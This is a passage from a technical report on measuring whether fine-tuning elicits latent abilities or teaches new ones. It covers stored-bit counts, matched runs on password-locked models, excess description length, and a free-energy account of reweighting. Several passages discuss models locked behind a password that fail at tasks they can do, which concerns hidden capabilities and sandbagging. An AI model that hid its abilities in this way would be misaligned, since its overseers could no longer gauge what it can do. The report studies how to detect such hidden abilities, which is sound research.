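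Random tokens would make a poor reference for ordinary fine-tuning, though. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, more than the 704 bits of a uniform guess, because its predictions favored normal text. Training had to undo that bias first, which could add to the measured change. Invented facts in ordinary sentences largely avoid this problem.

Tan and colleagues also tested made-up secrets, such as a two-digit code for a fictional user, which they planted among questions that the model could answer from the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes, while GRPO, a common RL method, stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were correct, so it rarely earned a reward. A reference case for RL therefore needs new content that the model can guess fairly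 often, such as arbitrary answers to yes-or-no questions.

Their addition experiment shows how much a control can change a result. They trained the same model separately with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, each to about 94% accuracy, and measured how many fewer bits it needed to encode answers from training than answers it hadn't seen. The gap was 215 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 113 for GRPO, a ratio of less than two. They then measured the gap between the same two sets of answers in models trained on other additions. These models had seen neither set, so their gaps of 22 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 55 for GRPO reflected a difference in difficulty between the sets. Subtracting those bits leaves 193 stored by supervised fine-tuning and 58 by GRPO, a ratio of more than three.

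### A matched comparison

A good comparison would combine both kinds of reference case. Researchers could invent a large collection of facts in the same style and split it at random into sets A and B. They would teach a model set A, hide it behind a password, and never show it set B. All further runs would start from this one locked model:

| Run | Training data | Check that the reference case works |
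|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Half of set A | Accuracy also rises on the other half of A |
| New learning | Half of set B | Accuracy rises on the training half of B but stays at chance on the other half |
| Case in question | The task under study | None, since the answer is unknown |

Every run would use the same optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, number of steps and number of training tokens. The researchers would repeat each run with many random seeds and compute the same scores for all three kinds of run. To estimate the likelihood ratio, they would divide the share of elicitation runs that score close to the case in question by the share of new-learning runs that do.

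Splitting the facts at random matters because known and unknown facts usually differ in other ways. A model tends to know facts about famous places and not about obscure ones, so a difference in the scores could come from what the facts are about rather than from whether the model already knew them.

A model may unlock set A long before it learns set B, so if researchers stop both runs at the same step, the model trained on set B may have learned little. If they stop at the same accuracy instead, the weights in the longer run have had more steps in which to change. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare the runs both at equal steps and at equal accuracy.

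Facts are also a poor reference for skills. To study a new skill, researchers could invent one, such as an arithmetic operation with an arbitrary rule, then teach it to one copy of the model and lock it there, while leaving it out of another copy.

Nobody seems to have published this whole comparison with activation, weight and feature measures. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They sorted facts about places into five levels by how often a base model completed them correctly, using 21 differently worded prompts and 10 attempts at each. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on facts from each level, with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of facts.

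Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% accuracy on test facts from all five levels after training on 1,920 facts it had never got right, and 57.5% after training on facts it had got right a quarter to half of the time. Ye and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on well-known facts. The divergence rose sharply with enough training data, especially when the model barely knew the training facts.

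So unfamiliar facts changed the model's behaviour more under a matched recipe. But the levels weren't random, and a fact the model already answers correctly isn't a hidden ability. Ye and colleagues found that they could set the most-changed weights back to their base values, undoing up to 90% of the updates, without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy improved. Much of the weight change was therefore unnecessary for what the model had learned.

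### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL), which measures how much a model absorbs from its training data. It relies on the fact that a model can compress answers it predicts well. Encoding the right answer takes 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024.

Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a base model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way. She encodes the next answer with the updated model, and so on. By the end, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model without receiving a single weight. The total number of bits she sent is

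$$\text{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on example $i$. Some of those bits would be necessary even with the finished model, because it still can't predict every answer perfectly. EDL subtracts them:

$$\text{EDL}=\text{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits that the finished model needs for an unseen answer.

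Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits. One already has a latent ability and improves after 10 examples, while the other has to learn the rule and improves only after 500.

| | Latent ability | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bits sent during training | 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 | 500 × 1 + 500 × 0.1 = 550 |
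| Bits needed by the finished model | 100 | 100 |
| EDL | 9 | 450 |

EDL depends on the weights only through the model's predictions, so reordering the units, rotating the activations or changing a weight that has no effect on the output leaves it the same. Two runs can therefore have the same EDL but very different weight distances.

The toy models of Donoway and colleagues show what EDL counts and what it leaves out:

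- If the labels are random, memorizing them doesn't help with unseen examples, so the expected EDL is zero. The network that memorized 100 coin flips would have an EDL of about zero despite storing 100 bits. Tan and colleagues count exactly those bits.
- If 1,024 rules are possible and each predicts a different answer to some question, one example identifies the rule. That answer costs 10 bits and later ones cost nothing, so the EDL is 10 bits.
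- If a rule applies to only 1% of test questions and saves 1 bit on each, it improves the average by just 0.01 bits. A broad test set can therefore hide a narrow new skill.
- If a task requires 100 separate concepts and examples arrive at random, seeing all of them takes about 520 examples on average. Each example adds more to EDL as the model approaches full coverage, and less afterwards.
- If the answers have a fixed format, the model learns it early and EDL per example jumps at the start. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

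The researchers preview a companion study that found the same patterns in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew, while in teaching it rose at first. When they taught a model multiplication in a different notation beforehand, it needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. This is good evidence because the researchers controlled whether the model already had the skill. CKA, weight distance and sparsity have not yet been tested this way.

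*Bits That Count* (2026), which appears to be that companion study, also reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance.

The preview also reports that LoRA started to perform worse than full fine-tuning above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained number in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. The adapter running out of capacity could explain the teaching figure, since Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits. The elicitation figure is far below that capacity, so something else must limit performance there. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

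EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. Computing it requires the training data and the losses from the first pass, so an outsider with only the two sets of weights can't do it. EDL also depends on the training recipe. If the learning rate is so low that the model stays at chance throughout the first pass and improves only on later ones, EDL will be high even for a latent ability. In the example above, it would be 900 bits instead of 9.

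EDL measures how much a model learned from the data, and a new fact can contain very little information. The insurer's choice of which office handles car claims is a single bit, so a model that learns it has a tiny EDL.

This also applies to counting trained parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, so training them can't teach the model a large body of new facts, though it could still teach it a short new rule.

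### Reweighting or extending what a model can do

Li and Liu approach the question through the base model's behaviour. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and high entropy. In their version, training minimises

$$\mathcal F(q)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[E(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $q$ is the trained model's distribution over answers, $p_0$ is the base model's, and $E$ is low for answers that training favours. If $E$ is the negative of the reward, the solution is the reweighting formula from the start of this report. For supervised fine-tuning, they define $E$ as $-\beta\log(p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. This expression diverges if the demonstrations contain something the base model gives zero probability, and training can then no longer be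 described as reweighting.

They distinguish four situations:

| Base model's behaviour | What an improvement requires |
|---|---|
| It already succeeds under ordinary sampling | Making the behaviour more reliable |
| It succeeds only once in many attempts | Selecting and reinforcing the rare successes |
| It can't keep up a long chain of unlikely steps | Search, feedback on individual steps, or tools |
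| It never succeeds | New information or a different learning process |

Li and Liu count the first two rows as elicitation. Even with a change score, researchers applying their account have to sample the base model many times on the same task and report the number of attempts, the prompts and the sampling settings. They also have to say where the demonstrations came from and whether training used search or tools.

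The base model may need a very large number of attempts. If it fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.03%. With the reward and penalty used in the first section, reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, which could turn a success rate of 0.03% into 87%. To be 95% confident that reweighting alone could not bring accuracy above 50%, we would need to see about 66,000 failures in a row.

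Repeated sampling can also make guessing look like knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random picks the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Giving the base model the same number of attempts at invented questions would show how much success to expect from guessing. A password-locked model, like the unlearned models in the previous section, may also fail every time at something it can do.

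The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this procedure would sort known cases. A natural test would be to run it on the locked and invented facts from the matched comparison.

### What to report

Anyone who uses a change score to argue for elicitation or new learning should report:

- Debiased CKA, with the number of inputs, the layers and the tokens compared, and a check that a few outliers don't determine the score.
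- Scores on probe sets from inside and outside the fine-tuning task.
- The number format of the weights and the tolerance for counting a weight as unchanged, preferably along with results from the 32-bit weights.
- The optimizer, learning rate, schedule, weight decay, batch size and number of steps, with scores from elicitation and new-learning runs that used the same recipe.
- A causal test, such as putting the base model's weights or activations back into the fine-tuned model.
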